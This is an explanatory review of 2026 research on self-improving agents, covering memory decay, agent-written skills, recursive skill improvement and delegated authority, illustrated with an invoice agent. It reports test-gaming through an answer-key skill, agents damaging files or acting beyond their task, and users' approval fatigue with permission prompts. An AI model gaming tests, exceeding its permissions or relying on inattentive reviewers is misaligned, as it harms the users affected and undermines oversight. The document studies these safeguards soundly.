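*EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could update their stored state with the same agents when their state carried over but updates were turned off. On tasks that often depended on facts and rules from earlier requests, updates raised the average score of an agent called Hermes from 68.4 to 74.8 but lowered that of another, Prime Agent, from 70.8 to 64.1. Both used the same base model. The runs were not repeated and did not all have the same budget, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

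### How stored knowledge decays

Memory can also get worse while the work stays the same. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions and identified four ways this happens. Suppose the invoice agent has a note that one supplier may charge up to €150 for freight. A summary may drop the figure. Notes about other suppliers may crowd it out of the search results. The clerk may raise the limit to €200 while the old note stays in the store. A new base model may lose the figure when it takes over rewriting the notes.

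No design did best on all four. The table compares three of them with GPT-6 Luna as the base model.

| Memory design | Facts missing from memory | Accuracy lost on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original text and searches it | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Rewrites its whole memory within a size limit | 97% | 17 points | 4% |
| Lets the model manage its own notes | 9% | 3 points | 6% |

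The store that kept everything increasingly returned similar entries instead of the right ones, and old versions competed with new ones for retrieval. The memory that rewrote itself tracked changes well but lost nearly all the facts that never changed.

The notes that the model managed itself look like the best choice only with a capable model. With the older GPT-4o mini, 76% of the facts were missing by the end. The design that searches the original text lost 37 points to crowding with either model, because even a more capable model can't use a passage that the search never returns. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model repairs only the stages of memory that it carries out itself.

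Replacing the model partway through had almost no effect on memory stores that keep the original text. In the worst case, a memory that rewrote itself retained a share of its stored facts 64 percentage points lower than in a run without the replacement. Companies that upgrade their base model might therefore want to stop the new model from rewriting old notes until they have tested the result.

Some of this decay is hard to notice. As the right passages disappeared from the search results, the agent seldom declined to answer and more often gave someone else's value. Zhu and colleagues caution that their instructions asked for a bare value, which discouraged the agent from admitting doubt. Accuracy fell further when they asked for work that depended on the fact, such as an email, instead of the fact itself, and most of the failed drafts still looked complete.

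*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested how an agent handles outdated facts in simulated customer service, IT and personal assistance. The agent had to use the current value of a fact that the user had changed. With search over past sessions, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in 35% to 70% of cases, depending on the type of work. With a list of facts in which new values overwrite old ones, it succeeded in 75% to 100%. Combining the two did worse than the list alone, because the search retrieved the old values.

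### Retrieved but not used

A correct note in the model's input can still have no effect. The search returned the latest value in 55 of Mishra and Mishra's cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Their automatic check missed some cases where the agent had used the value in a different format, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

Zhao and colleagues altered the stored experience. When they emptied or replaced records of whole past runs, performance dropped on most tasks. When they scrambled short lessons, or replaced them with irrelevant ones or meaningless symbols, performance often hardly changed. In one system, removing the lessons made the agent worse at using websites, but replacing them with symbols mostly did not. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from having some text in that part of the input, regardless of its content.

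This is hard to reconcile with the banking experiment, where short rules apparently made a large difference. The most likely explanation is that those rules were more specific. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the ineffective lessons were vague, and that lessons mattered less when the base model already had enough knowledge to do the task. Spark's rules supplied exact actions and values that the model couldn't otherwise have had, as does "book pallets to warehousing."

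When agents retrieve experience also matters. In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026), the same group let agents fetch stored experience only when they judged they needed guidance. Across seven base models, this generally worked better than supplying it once at the start or at every step. The agents mostly fetched experience at difficult points, and they did worse when the researchers removed it there.

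In coding, many useful notes also went unused. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) analyzed 8,000 attempts to fix real software problems, made with three memory systems in four configurations. Success rates stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the rate without memory. Most of the notes that reached the agent were irrelevant, and it ignored between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones, depending on the system. When the agent acted on a note, the note helped far more often than it misled. An AI judge reviewing the attempts found harmful use in only 16, 5 of which still succeeded.

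## Learned procedures: skills that agents write, test and reuse

Every month the invoice agent compares supplier statements with the company's bookings. The comparison takes perhaps a dozen steps, and a short program can do some of them more reliably than a language model. This method doesn't fit in a short note such as "pallets belong to warehousing", so the agent saves it as a skill.

Anthropic introduced a common format for skills in October 2025, and other companies' agents, including OpenAI's Codex, now load skills in the same format. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder that must contain a file called SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. The invoice agent's skill might look like this (invented):

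| Part | Content | When it enters the model's input |
|---|---|---|
| Name | supplier-statement-check | At the start of every run |
| Description | Compares a supplier's monthly statement with our bookings. Use when a statement arrives. | At the start of every run |
| Instructions | Match by invoice number, then by amount. Ignore payments from the last three days. List promised credit notes that never came. | When the agent decides to use the skill |
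| Reference file | Column layouts of the twelve largest suppliers | When the statement comes from one of them |
| Script | A program that finds lines without a matching booking | When the agent needs to read the code; otherwise it just runs it |

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* calls this staged loading "progressive disclosure". It saves a lot of space. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 760,000 public skills and found that the median instruction file has about 1,200 tokens. A hundred such files would add about 120,000 tokens to every run, while a hundred descriptions need only a few thousand. But the agent has to decide from a sentence or two whether a skill is worth opening.

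Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of such skills, distinguish them from memories of events and facts: a skill stores how to act, and a memory stores what happened. They define a skill as four parts:

S = (C, π, T, R)

C is the condition for using the skill, π is the policy that turns a situation into actions, T is the stopping condition, and R is the interface (the skill's name, inputs and outputs). For the statement check, C holds when a statement arrives, π is the matching procedure, and T holds once every line has a match or appears on a list of exceptions. The note about pallets has a condition and an answer, but no sequence of steps or stopping point. The distinction between notes and skills isn't sharp, since a long note with three steps is nearly a skill.

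Agents began building their own skill libraries with Voyager, a 2023 system that played Minecraft. It attempted increasingly hard tasks. When it succeeded at a new one, it saved the program it had written as a skill that it could combine with others.

### Skills written by people and by agents

Voyager saved a skill only after it had worked. Many agents can write a skill without testing it, and the results are poor. Li and colleagues measured this with 87 tasks in eight fields, from software to natural science. Most would take a specialist more than an hour, and a program checks each result. People wrote the accompanying skills, and the organizers rejected any that gave away a task's answer.

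These human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness. The gains were largest on tasks that depend on a specialized method. In one task, the agent had to identify flood risks from measurements of river flow. Without skills, agents passed only 1.9% of the time, mostly because they improvised the statistics. With a skill that specified the probability distribution the US Geological Survey uses and the functions that fit it, they passed 68.5% of the time.

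On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also tried skills that agents had written for themselves. They instructed one session of the agent to study the task and write skills for it, but not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Harness and model | No skills | Skills by the agent | Skills by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
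| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The human-written skills added 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, and the agents' own skills cost them 8.1 to 11.5.

Li and colleagues looked for the causes in a small set of runs with extreme results. In one, the first session made a correct file while exploring but spent so long on its skill that the second session produced nothing. In another, the agent wrote into its skill that a 3D scan was in millimeters and that it had to convert the units. The next session relied on this and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The organizers later changed the test to accept the millimeter reading as well, so the agent's assumption was more reasonable than the error suggests. The clearest success came from a skill that listed the exact parts of an app that the test would check, so it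 served as an answer key for one task.

With Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened its skills in ten of the twelve runs examined, so they were no use in those ten. But an unopened skill should not change the pass rate, which leaves much of the drop in scores on those two harnesses unexplained.

A second benchmark, *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026), found that self-written skills made almost no difference to agents' scores on investment tasks, such as building a portfolio or checking it against a client's limits. Human-written skills raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528 on a scale from 0 to 1, while self-written ones raised it only to 0.371 and doubled the median number of tokens used. The human-written skills came with calculation tools that the agents without skills lacked, so the larger gain reflects working code as well as good instructions.

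Human-written skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, often because they prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. Tasks with short skills gained 19.0 points, those with medium-length skills gained 21.5, and the five with the longest skills gained 0.7. Each group contains different tasks, so length may not be the cause, but the pattern gives some reason to keep a statement check to one page.

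### Finding a skill among 34,000

In SkillsBench, the right skills are already in the agent's folder, but an agent with access to a large collection first has to find the right ones. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) gathered 34,198 public skills and ran three models on 84 of the SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
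|---|---|---|---|
| Agent must load all the task's skills | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Agent decides which of them to load | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches the collection, which includes them | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches the collection without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

When Claude could choose which skills to open, it opened all of a task's skills in only 49% of runs. That share fell to 31% when Liu and colleagues added unrelated skills to the folder, and the pass rate fell to 43.5%. Having to search for skills caused further losses, because even the best search method returned only about two thirds of the right skills in its first five results. When only general skills were available, Claude still did 3 points better than with no skills, and the other two models did slightly worse than with none.

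Liu and colleagues also object that the human-written skills in SkillsBench fit their tasks too closely. For a task about counting flood days, three skills together supply the data service, the address of the flood thresholds and the code for counting. Li and colleagues screened the skills for answers, but a skill without answers can still be a recipe for one narrow kind of task. This objection matters more for the idea that a growing library makes an agent better at unfamiliar work than for the invoice agent, which checks the same suppliers' statements every month and needs such a recipe.

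Agents can recover part of the loss by adapting the skills they find. In one experiment, the agent first attempted the task, then combined the useful parts of the retrieved skills into a new one. This raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection contained the right skills, but not when it lacked them (38.4% to 37.9%). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with no skills of its own, Claude passed 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with retrieved skills and 65.5% with adapted ones. The practice attempt may account for some of these gains, but the results suggest that adapting skills helps mainly when they already contain the necessary knowledge.

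### A skill for improving skills

If untested skills fail, one remedy is to test and revise them before use. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the procedure for testing and revising skills is also a skill, called the meta-skill. A "meta agent" follows the meta-skill, and a task agent tries out the resulting skills. Both use the same base model, GPT-6 Luna.

One of their tasks was to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. The initial skill contained only general advice, and the task agent failed every test with it. Each round of improvement has six steps:

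1. The meta agent reads the archive of earlier versions, with their scores and reviews.
2. It has the task agent attempt training tasks with the current version and reads the traces. Here, every single part had passed, but a file that combined several parts had failed a geometry check because the task agent had grouped and positioned them wrongly.
3. It writes one or two candidates. For each, it records what it observed, what it changed, what it expects to happen and which result would prove it wrong. In this case it added an export script, and another failure of the geometry check would have counted against the change.
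4. It tests the candidates on a validation set and checks whether the task agent opened them.
5. A separate reviewer agent, which can't see the meta agent's reasoning, examines each candidate. It rejects those that change nothing of substance, that the task agent never opened, or that don't work as written.
6. The meta agent picks the version to continue from, which may be an older one, or stops. It can create at most four candidates per skill.

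The finished skill for the 3D scene passed all five of its final tests.

The same six steps can improve the meta-skill. To score it, the system measures how much it helps with several improvement jobs:

g(m, q) = S(s\*; T) − S(s₀; T)

Here m is the meta-skill and q is one job, made up of an initial skill s₀, a set of tasks T and a limit on the number of candidates. S is a skill's average reward on those tasks, and s\* is the skill that the meta agent produces by following m. If s₀ earns 0.2 and s\* earns 0.7, then g is 0.5. The meta-skill's score is the average of g over all jobs. During this stage, the meta agent follows the same document that it is revising.

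The first revision changed how the meta agent chooses among candidates. In the 3D scene job, the meta agent had followed the original meta-skill and accepted two candidates in a row while the same geometry check kept failing, even though the second only tied with the first. Under the revised version, a tied candidate can win only if its trace shows progress on the failure it was meant to fix. The meta-skill's score rose from 0.55 to 0.83. When Tao and colleagues later used the improved version on 83 tasks, the meta agent selected 54% of tied candidates, down from 83%.

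These were the pass rates on the 83 tasks, which come from SkillsBench:

| Skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent just before the task | 42.9% |
| Written with Anthropic's skill-creator | 48.0% |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier system with a fixed procedure | 54.5% |
| Skill∞ with its original meta-skill | 55.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with its improved meta-skill | 60.7% |

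### Why tested skills do better

Most of the improvement over untested skills came before the system changed its own procedure. The researchers' original meta-skill was already 13 points ahead of skills the agent wrote just before the task. Its steps address the failures Li and colleagues found. A test run can expose a wrong unit before anyone relies on it, the check in step 4 catches a skill the task agent never opens, and writing the skill no longer takes time away from the task.

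With only a few test runs, a useless change can score higher by luck, and the agent that wrote it may be inclined to believe in it. A reviewer that sees only the two versions, the proposal and the evidence can stop such a change. However, Tao and colleagues didn't run the system without the reviewer, so its contribution is unknown.

The comparison with self-written skills is also uneven because the original meta-skill lets the meta agent read the tests and reference solutions of the training tasks. That is far more help than an agent gets when it writes a skill from the task description alone. An office could give its agent similar help. The oven maker has last year's supplier statements and the clerk's finished comparisons, so it could let the agent develop its skill on the statements from January to August and test the skill on the rest.

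Human-written skills were still better in several fields, leading by 17 points in cybersecurity, 10 in natural science and 11 in finance. But Skill∞ passed 30.5% of attempts at tasks that the agent had never solved with or without human-written skills. A company could sensibly have its staff write a procedure and let the agent improve it, though Tao and colleagues started with nearly empty skills and didn't test this.

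### What the search costs

Improving one skill used about 8.7 million input tokens and 66,000 output tokens. Most of the input was repeated text that the provider had stored and could process more cheaply. SkillEvolver used about the same amount. Improving the meta-skill cost as much as improving eleven ordinary skills, but it is done only once. Spread over 83 skills, it added less than 15% to the cost of each.

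More searching produced better skills. On a subset of tasks, the pass rate rose from 47.5% with one candidate to 82.5% with eight, compared with 12.5% for the agent without a skill. Tao and colleagues chose tasks the system had already done well on, so other tasks would probably gain less. Using several million tokens to find a skill is easier to justify for a statement check that runs sixty times a month than for a report the company writes once a year.

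### How far this is recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that a system improves the procedure by which it improves. Skill∞ literally meets this definition, and the change in its procedure raised the pass rate from 55.9% to 60.7%. Fourteen tasks in mathematics and media account for 3.9 of the 4.8 points gained, and the pass rate fell slightly in cybersecurity, natural science and industrial tasks.

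The loop was also short, with a limit of four candidate revisions. The first raised the meta-skill's score, the second tied with the first, and the system selected neither of the next two. One gain followed by a tie is too little evidence to tell whether improvements speed up, slow down or stop.

The base model doesn't change, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the gains to what a skill can express. A better procedure can point the model to the right trace, but the same model still has to interpret it. The system also relies on automatic scoring, which confines the method to work that a program can grade. It can't alter that scoring, so it can't raise its score by weakening the tests. A program can check a supplier statement against the clerk's result, but it can't easily check whether an email to an annoyed supplier struck the right tone.

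### Do the improvements last?

The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a stored change counts as an improvement only if reusing it helps with later tasks. A skill can pass its tests and still fail on new work, and later revisions can damage it. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoPathBench, a benchmark for tracking skills and memories through a series of updates.

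Its agents trade in simulated markets based partly on real cryptocurrency data. The score is the account's return, minus penalties for breaking trading limits and for excessive losses along the way. Each of the 1,800 streams has five learning episodes, and the agent may update its stored state after each one. Before the first episode and after every update, the researchers freeze a copy of that state and test it on episodes that the agent never learns from.

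There are three kinds of stream. In the first, all five episodes teach the same pattern, such as prices that return to a typical level. In the second, two episodes teach a pattern and three teach unrelated ones. In the third, the pattern reverses after three episodes, so the agent has to revise what it has learned.

The table shows five methods of improving skills, each compared with an agent that stores nothing. A positive number in the fourth column means that the agent using the method forgot more than the agent that stores nothing.

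| Method | Similar new episodes | Changed conditions | Loss after unrelated learning | Gain two updates after a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 | −0.21 | +0.28 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.82 | +0.29 | −0.48 | +0.23 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 | +0.53 | +0.41 |
| SkillGrad | +0.56 | −0.38 | −0.22 | +0.62 |
| SkillX | +0.25 | −0.09 | −0.66 | +0.19 |

All five helped on similar episodes, but only two still helped when the researchers changed how the market looked to the agent or who else was trading. SkillBoost, which did best, comes from the same research group as the benchmark.

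Forgetting was rare but sometimes severe. SkillOpt's performance dropped after unrelated learning in 20.8% of cases, slightly less often than for the agent that stored nothing, whose results also vary by chance. But SkillOpt's drops were larger, averaging 5.6 points compared with 3.1 for the other agent. Interference between stored lessons therefore affects skills as well as memory notes, though an average can hide it.

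No method reliably revised an outdated rule. The gains in the last column are positive, but none of the effects on revision remained statistically significant after Lin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. SkillBoost recovered after the first episode with the new pattern but lost more than half of that gain after the second.

The order of the episodes also mattered. In a smaller test with the same five episodes, SkillOpt finished 5.6 points ahead of the agent that stored nothing when the episodes ran in their original order, but 3.9 points behind it when they ran in reverse. SkillBoost did much better in the reverse order. Two companies could therefore give identical agents the same cases in different orders and end up with skills of very different quality. All these results come from trading, where luck plays a large part, and office procedures may well be more stable.

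### Choosing among candidates

The agents in EvoPathBench often wrote a good update and then failed to choose it. When Lin and colleagues let a simple updater write four candidates at a time instead of one, the best candidate improved by 0.50 points, but the gap between it and the candidate the system saved grew by 0.16 points. Results under changed conditions fell by 1.46 points.

The system chooses between candidates by comparing them on earlier training cases. When the researchers tested every candidate on unseen episodes, the two sets of results agreed only about 57% of the time. Stricter rules for accepting an update cut the share of harmful choices from 12.4% to 6.2%, mainly because the system accepted fewer updates. But it now missed a better candidate 16.5% of the time, and the two sets of results agreed no more often than before.

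This seems to conflict with Skill∞, where more candidates led to much better results. Test quality probably explains the difference, since a geometry check gives nearly the same result every time, while a trading profit can come from luck. The first revision of the meta-skill in Skill∞ also dealt with selection, so selection was the hard part in both studies.

Choosing a skill is hardest when the rules of the work have changed. In one case from EvoPathBench, SkillBoost had to choose a trading skill after a reversal, based on three earlier tasks and one new one. The table shows each candidate skill's gain over using no skill.

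| Candidate | Average on earlier tasks | New task | Average on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.7 | +3.4 | +0.3 |
| B | −2.9 | +12.1 | +0.8 |
| C | +5.3 | −8.9 | +1.7 |

SkillBoost rejected all three candidates. It requires that fewer than a quarter of the test cases get worse, so with four cases a single decline rules out a candidate. Without that rule it would have chosen C, which has the best average but does badly on the only task that reflects the new conditions. B suits the new conditions best, but SkillBoost would have chosen it only if it had used the two most recent tasks alone.

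The oven maker could have the same problem. Suppose its accountant wants freight in a separate account from January. Every invoice in last year's test set now has the wrong answer, and a skill that follows the new rule will fail the test. Someone has to remove or correct the old cases first, and the agent can't tell from the cases alone which are out of date.

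## Delegated authority: from drafts to approved actions to standing permission

The invoice agent's overnight email about the credit note stayed in the outbox until morning only because the agent didn't have permission to send it. A better skill wouldn't have shortened the wait, because the email was already written.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose that an agent should earn such permission in steps, separately for each skill. The invoice agent might book domestic invoices on its own while it still only watches how the clerk handles disputes. Their framework has four tiers, which could look like this for invoices:

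| Tier | What the agent does | Who decides | Who bears the delay | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reads invoices and the clerk's bookings but produces nothing | The clerk, who does all the work | The company, which gets no benefit yet | The agent learns the clerk's mistakes along with her methods |
| Sandbox | Drafts bookings that have no effect on the accounts | The clerk, who reviews every draft | The clerk, who reads drafts on top of her usual work | Weak drafts cost more time than they save |
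| Draft | Submits bookings and emails for approval | The clerk, one action at a time | Suppliers and colleagues, who wait until she approves | She approves without reading |
| Autonomous | Acts alone within limits | Whoever set the limits, in advance | Nobody at first, then whoever has to undo an error | An error repeats many times before anyone notices |

An agent at the autonomous tier has standing permission to act. It no longer has to wait for someone to approve each action, but this also means that nobody checks its work before it takes effect.

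### Moving up and down

The agent can't promote itself. To leave the observe tier, it needs only a person's authorization after a set number of sessions. Later promotions depend on how often people correct its work. Weber and Taneja divide the agent's outputs for one skill into equal batches and compute a correction rate for each batch W:

ρ(W) = outputs in W that needed a correction / all outputs in W

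The agent moves up a tier when it meets all of these conditions:

- The correction rate in the latest batch is lower than it was three batches earlier.
- The rate in the latest batch is no higher than a fixed limit.
- If the company has a validated automatic quality score, a large enough share of the batch reaches the required score.
- A person has explicitly authorized the promotion.

The system demotes a skill automatically, without needing authorization, when the correction rate rises above a second limit or when unfamiliar inputs make the agent too uncertain.

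Suppose the oven maker uses batches of 50 invoices and a correction limit of 5%. In the sandbox, the clerk corrects 12 drafts in the first batch, then 7, 4 and 2. The fourth batch's correction rate of 4% is below both the limit and the first batch's 24%, so the head of accounts can move the agent to the draft tier. Its bookings now take effect as soon as the clerk approves them. Four batches later the rate has fallen to 2%, and the head of accounts lets the agent book domestic invoices under €1,000 without approval.

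In January the accountant moves freight to a separate account. The clerk checks 50 recent bookings and has to correct 9. That is 18%, above the company's demotion limit of 10%, so the system returns the agent to the draft tier. To regain its permission, the agent has to meet every condition again and get a new authorization.

Under the first condition, an agent that makes no mistakes from the start can never move up, because its correction rate can't fall.

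More seriously, a low correction rate may mean the clerk has stopped reading. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend monitoring reviewers too, by occasionally planting errors for them to catch. For example, the company could deliberately book a pallet invoice to production and see whether the clerk notices.

The problem gets worse at the autonomous tier, because people can't correct bookings they haven't read. Without the clerk's spot check in January, the measured rate would have stayed near zero and the agent would have had no corrections to learn from. Wider authority can therefore slow the improvement of memory and skills even as the agent gets more work done.

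Weber and Taneja, of the company Pheo, ran a small pilot of their framework's quality scoring. They didn't test its promotion rules, which are still only a design.

### How users hand over authority

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hand over authority much less formally. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the agent by default asked users to approve its actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

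Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users supervise by approving each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but part of the increase follows from the change in settings, because interrupting is the main way left to intervene when the agent doesn't ask for approval.

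The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing from the beginning to let the agent run.

Anthropic also found that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. The increase was steady and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than users give them. But the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so this evidence comes from a tiny share of use.

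Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports that people were active for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the longest Claude Code turns, compared with 9% of short ones. But Jellyfish ends a turn whenever a person gives new input, so long turns almost have to show little human involvement. Some were also long only because the agent was waiting for automated tests to finish.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had given the agent standing permission to run certain shell commands (text commands that control the computer) without asking. This share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions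 started with permission prompts switched off entirely.

Rules like these can be much broader than the user needs. If the invoice agent asks for permission every time it runs its statement-check script, the clerk may allow all Python programs to stop the requests. The agent can then also run a Python program that deletes files without asking.

### An experiment with a dangerous command

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. To find out how carefully people read them, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command could not run.

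Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode had allowed. Both allowed the remaining 110.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, in which people who see many similar requests stop paying attention to them. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

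The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a careless approval had no consequences for them. A developer with a real customer database would probably check more carefully before approving. Anthropic also designed the study, built the automated check and sells the product that contains it.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety system flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But auto mode was still optional, so the users who chose it may have differed from the rest, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

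Even so, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14. On October 22 it announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer releases of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan. Users who want the agent to ask for permission now have to change the default.

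Auto mode is designed to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the failures examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, asking the agent to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

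### Has approval become a formality?

The 97% approval rate doesn't settle this question, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 out of 100 prompts if 97 were harmless. The experiment is better evidence, and it suggests that manual approval gives little protection, especially late in a long session.

But people still use their judgment. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan describes the whole job in terms the user understands, while a permission prompt often shows one technical step out of hundreds. Users may have moved their attention to the decisions where it makes the most difference.

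A user who is good at rejecting bad plans can still miss a dangerous command. For example, a plan to remove duplicate bookings may be sensible, but the command that carries it out may delete last year's accounts.

Independent studies support both readings. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests, and 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents during the work. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

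In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they review an agent's code and approve its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. We can therefore infer little about how carefully developers check an agent's actions from how carefully they review its code.

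Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they didn't make up for it with other safeguards. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

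About 65% of people in the survey intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This is consistent with the high rejection rate for plans.

Developers' autonomy ratings depended much more on the developer than on the type of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities. If the same is true of accounts departments, two companies could give identical agents very different amounts of authority over the same invoices.

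These surveys rely on self-reports. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, instead tested the behavior of 113 people without software backgrounds. Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day with 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The table shows how many of those seven each group blocked.

| How people gave permission | Share of the seven actions blocked |
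|---|---|
| They approved or refused every action | 59.6% |
| A model handled some actions and asked about the rest | 53.9% |
| They set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 39.6% |

People who decided on every action did far better here than in Anthropic's experiment. They saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, about familiar things such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Short sessions and understandable prompts may therefore prevent much of the failure. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because going beyond the task isn't always harmful. For example, one of the seven actions that did so was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people approved.

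In the second group, the model referred all seven actions to users, who approved 46% of them. Unless an automated check can block actions itself, as Claude Code's auto mode can, its benefit is limited by how well users judge the actions it refers to them.

The result for rules set in advance was surprisingly weak. People chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which put off the decision until the action came up. When they were then asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved two thirds of them. Yan added some participants to this group after the original random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

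Even an attentive reviewer can miss a harmful action if the prompt is poor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

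The evidence suggests that many people treat individual approvals as a formality but still pay attention to whether the agent has understood the job. Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in fewer prompts, but the independent evidence gives its argument some support. That evidence doesn't show that watching and interrupting an agent would catch the dangerous actions that approval misses.

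### Scope, expiry and revocation

If people can't review every action well, the limits on a standing permission matter more. A permission's scope defines what the agent may do, with which data and up to what amount. Its expiry is the date it ends, and revocation means withdrawing it before then. For example, the clerk could let the invoice agent email the sixty listed suppliers about missing credit notes of up to €500 until March 31.

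*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends standing permissions for routine tasks that are low-stakes and easily reversed, and permissions that adapt to the risk for high-stakes tasks. By this standard, the agent could have standing permission to save draft bookings, because the clerk can delete them. An email is harder to take back, and a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

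A permission can also last too long within a single task. For example, the agent might need access to the supplier database to correct one address, then keep that access while it works through forty invoices. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that removes a permission once the agent has finished the step that required it. In a test, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to reuse such a permission, while a version without revocation allowed them all. Both versions completed the tasks equally well. The test was small and controlled, and the method works only if every action passes through PORTICO.

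For agents that run on a schedule, often unattended, *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates long-term permission from the authority to act. The owner signs a standing delegation that specifies the maximum scope, the schedule and a fixed end date. The agent can't act on the delegation directly. At each scheduled run, the system uses it to issue a short-lived permission for that run alone. Once the delegation expires, the system can't issue any more permissions.

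Revocation has to apply to work already under way. Suppose that at five o'clock the clerk withdraws the agent's permission to email suppliers, but twelve emails are scheduled for six. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that revocation should stop such pending actions, cancel the agent's active login credentials and, where applicable, require the deletion of data.

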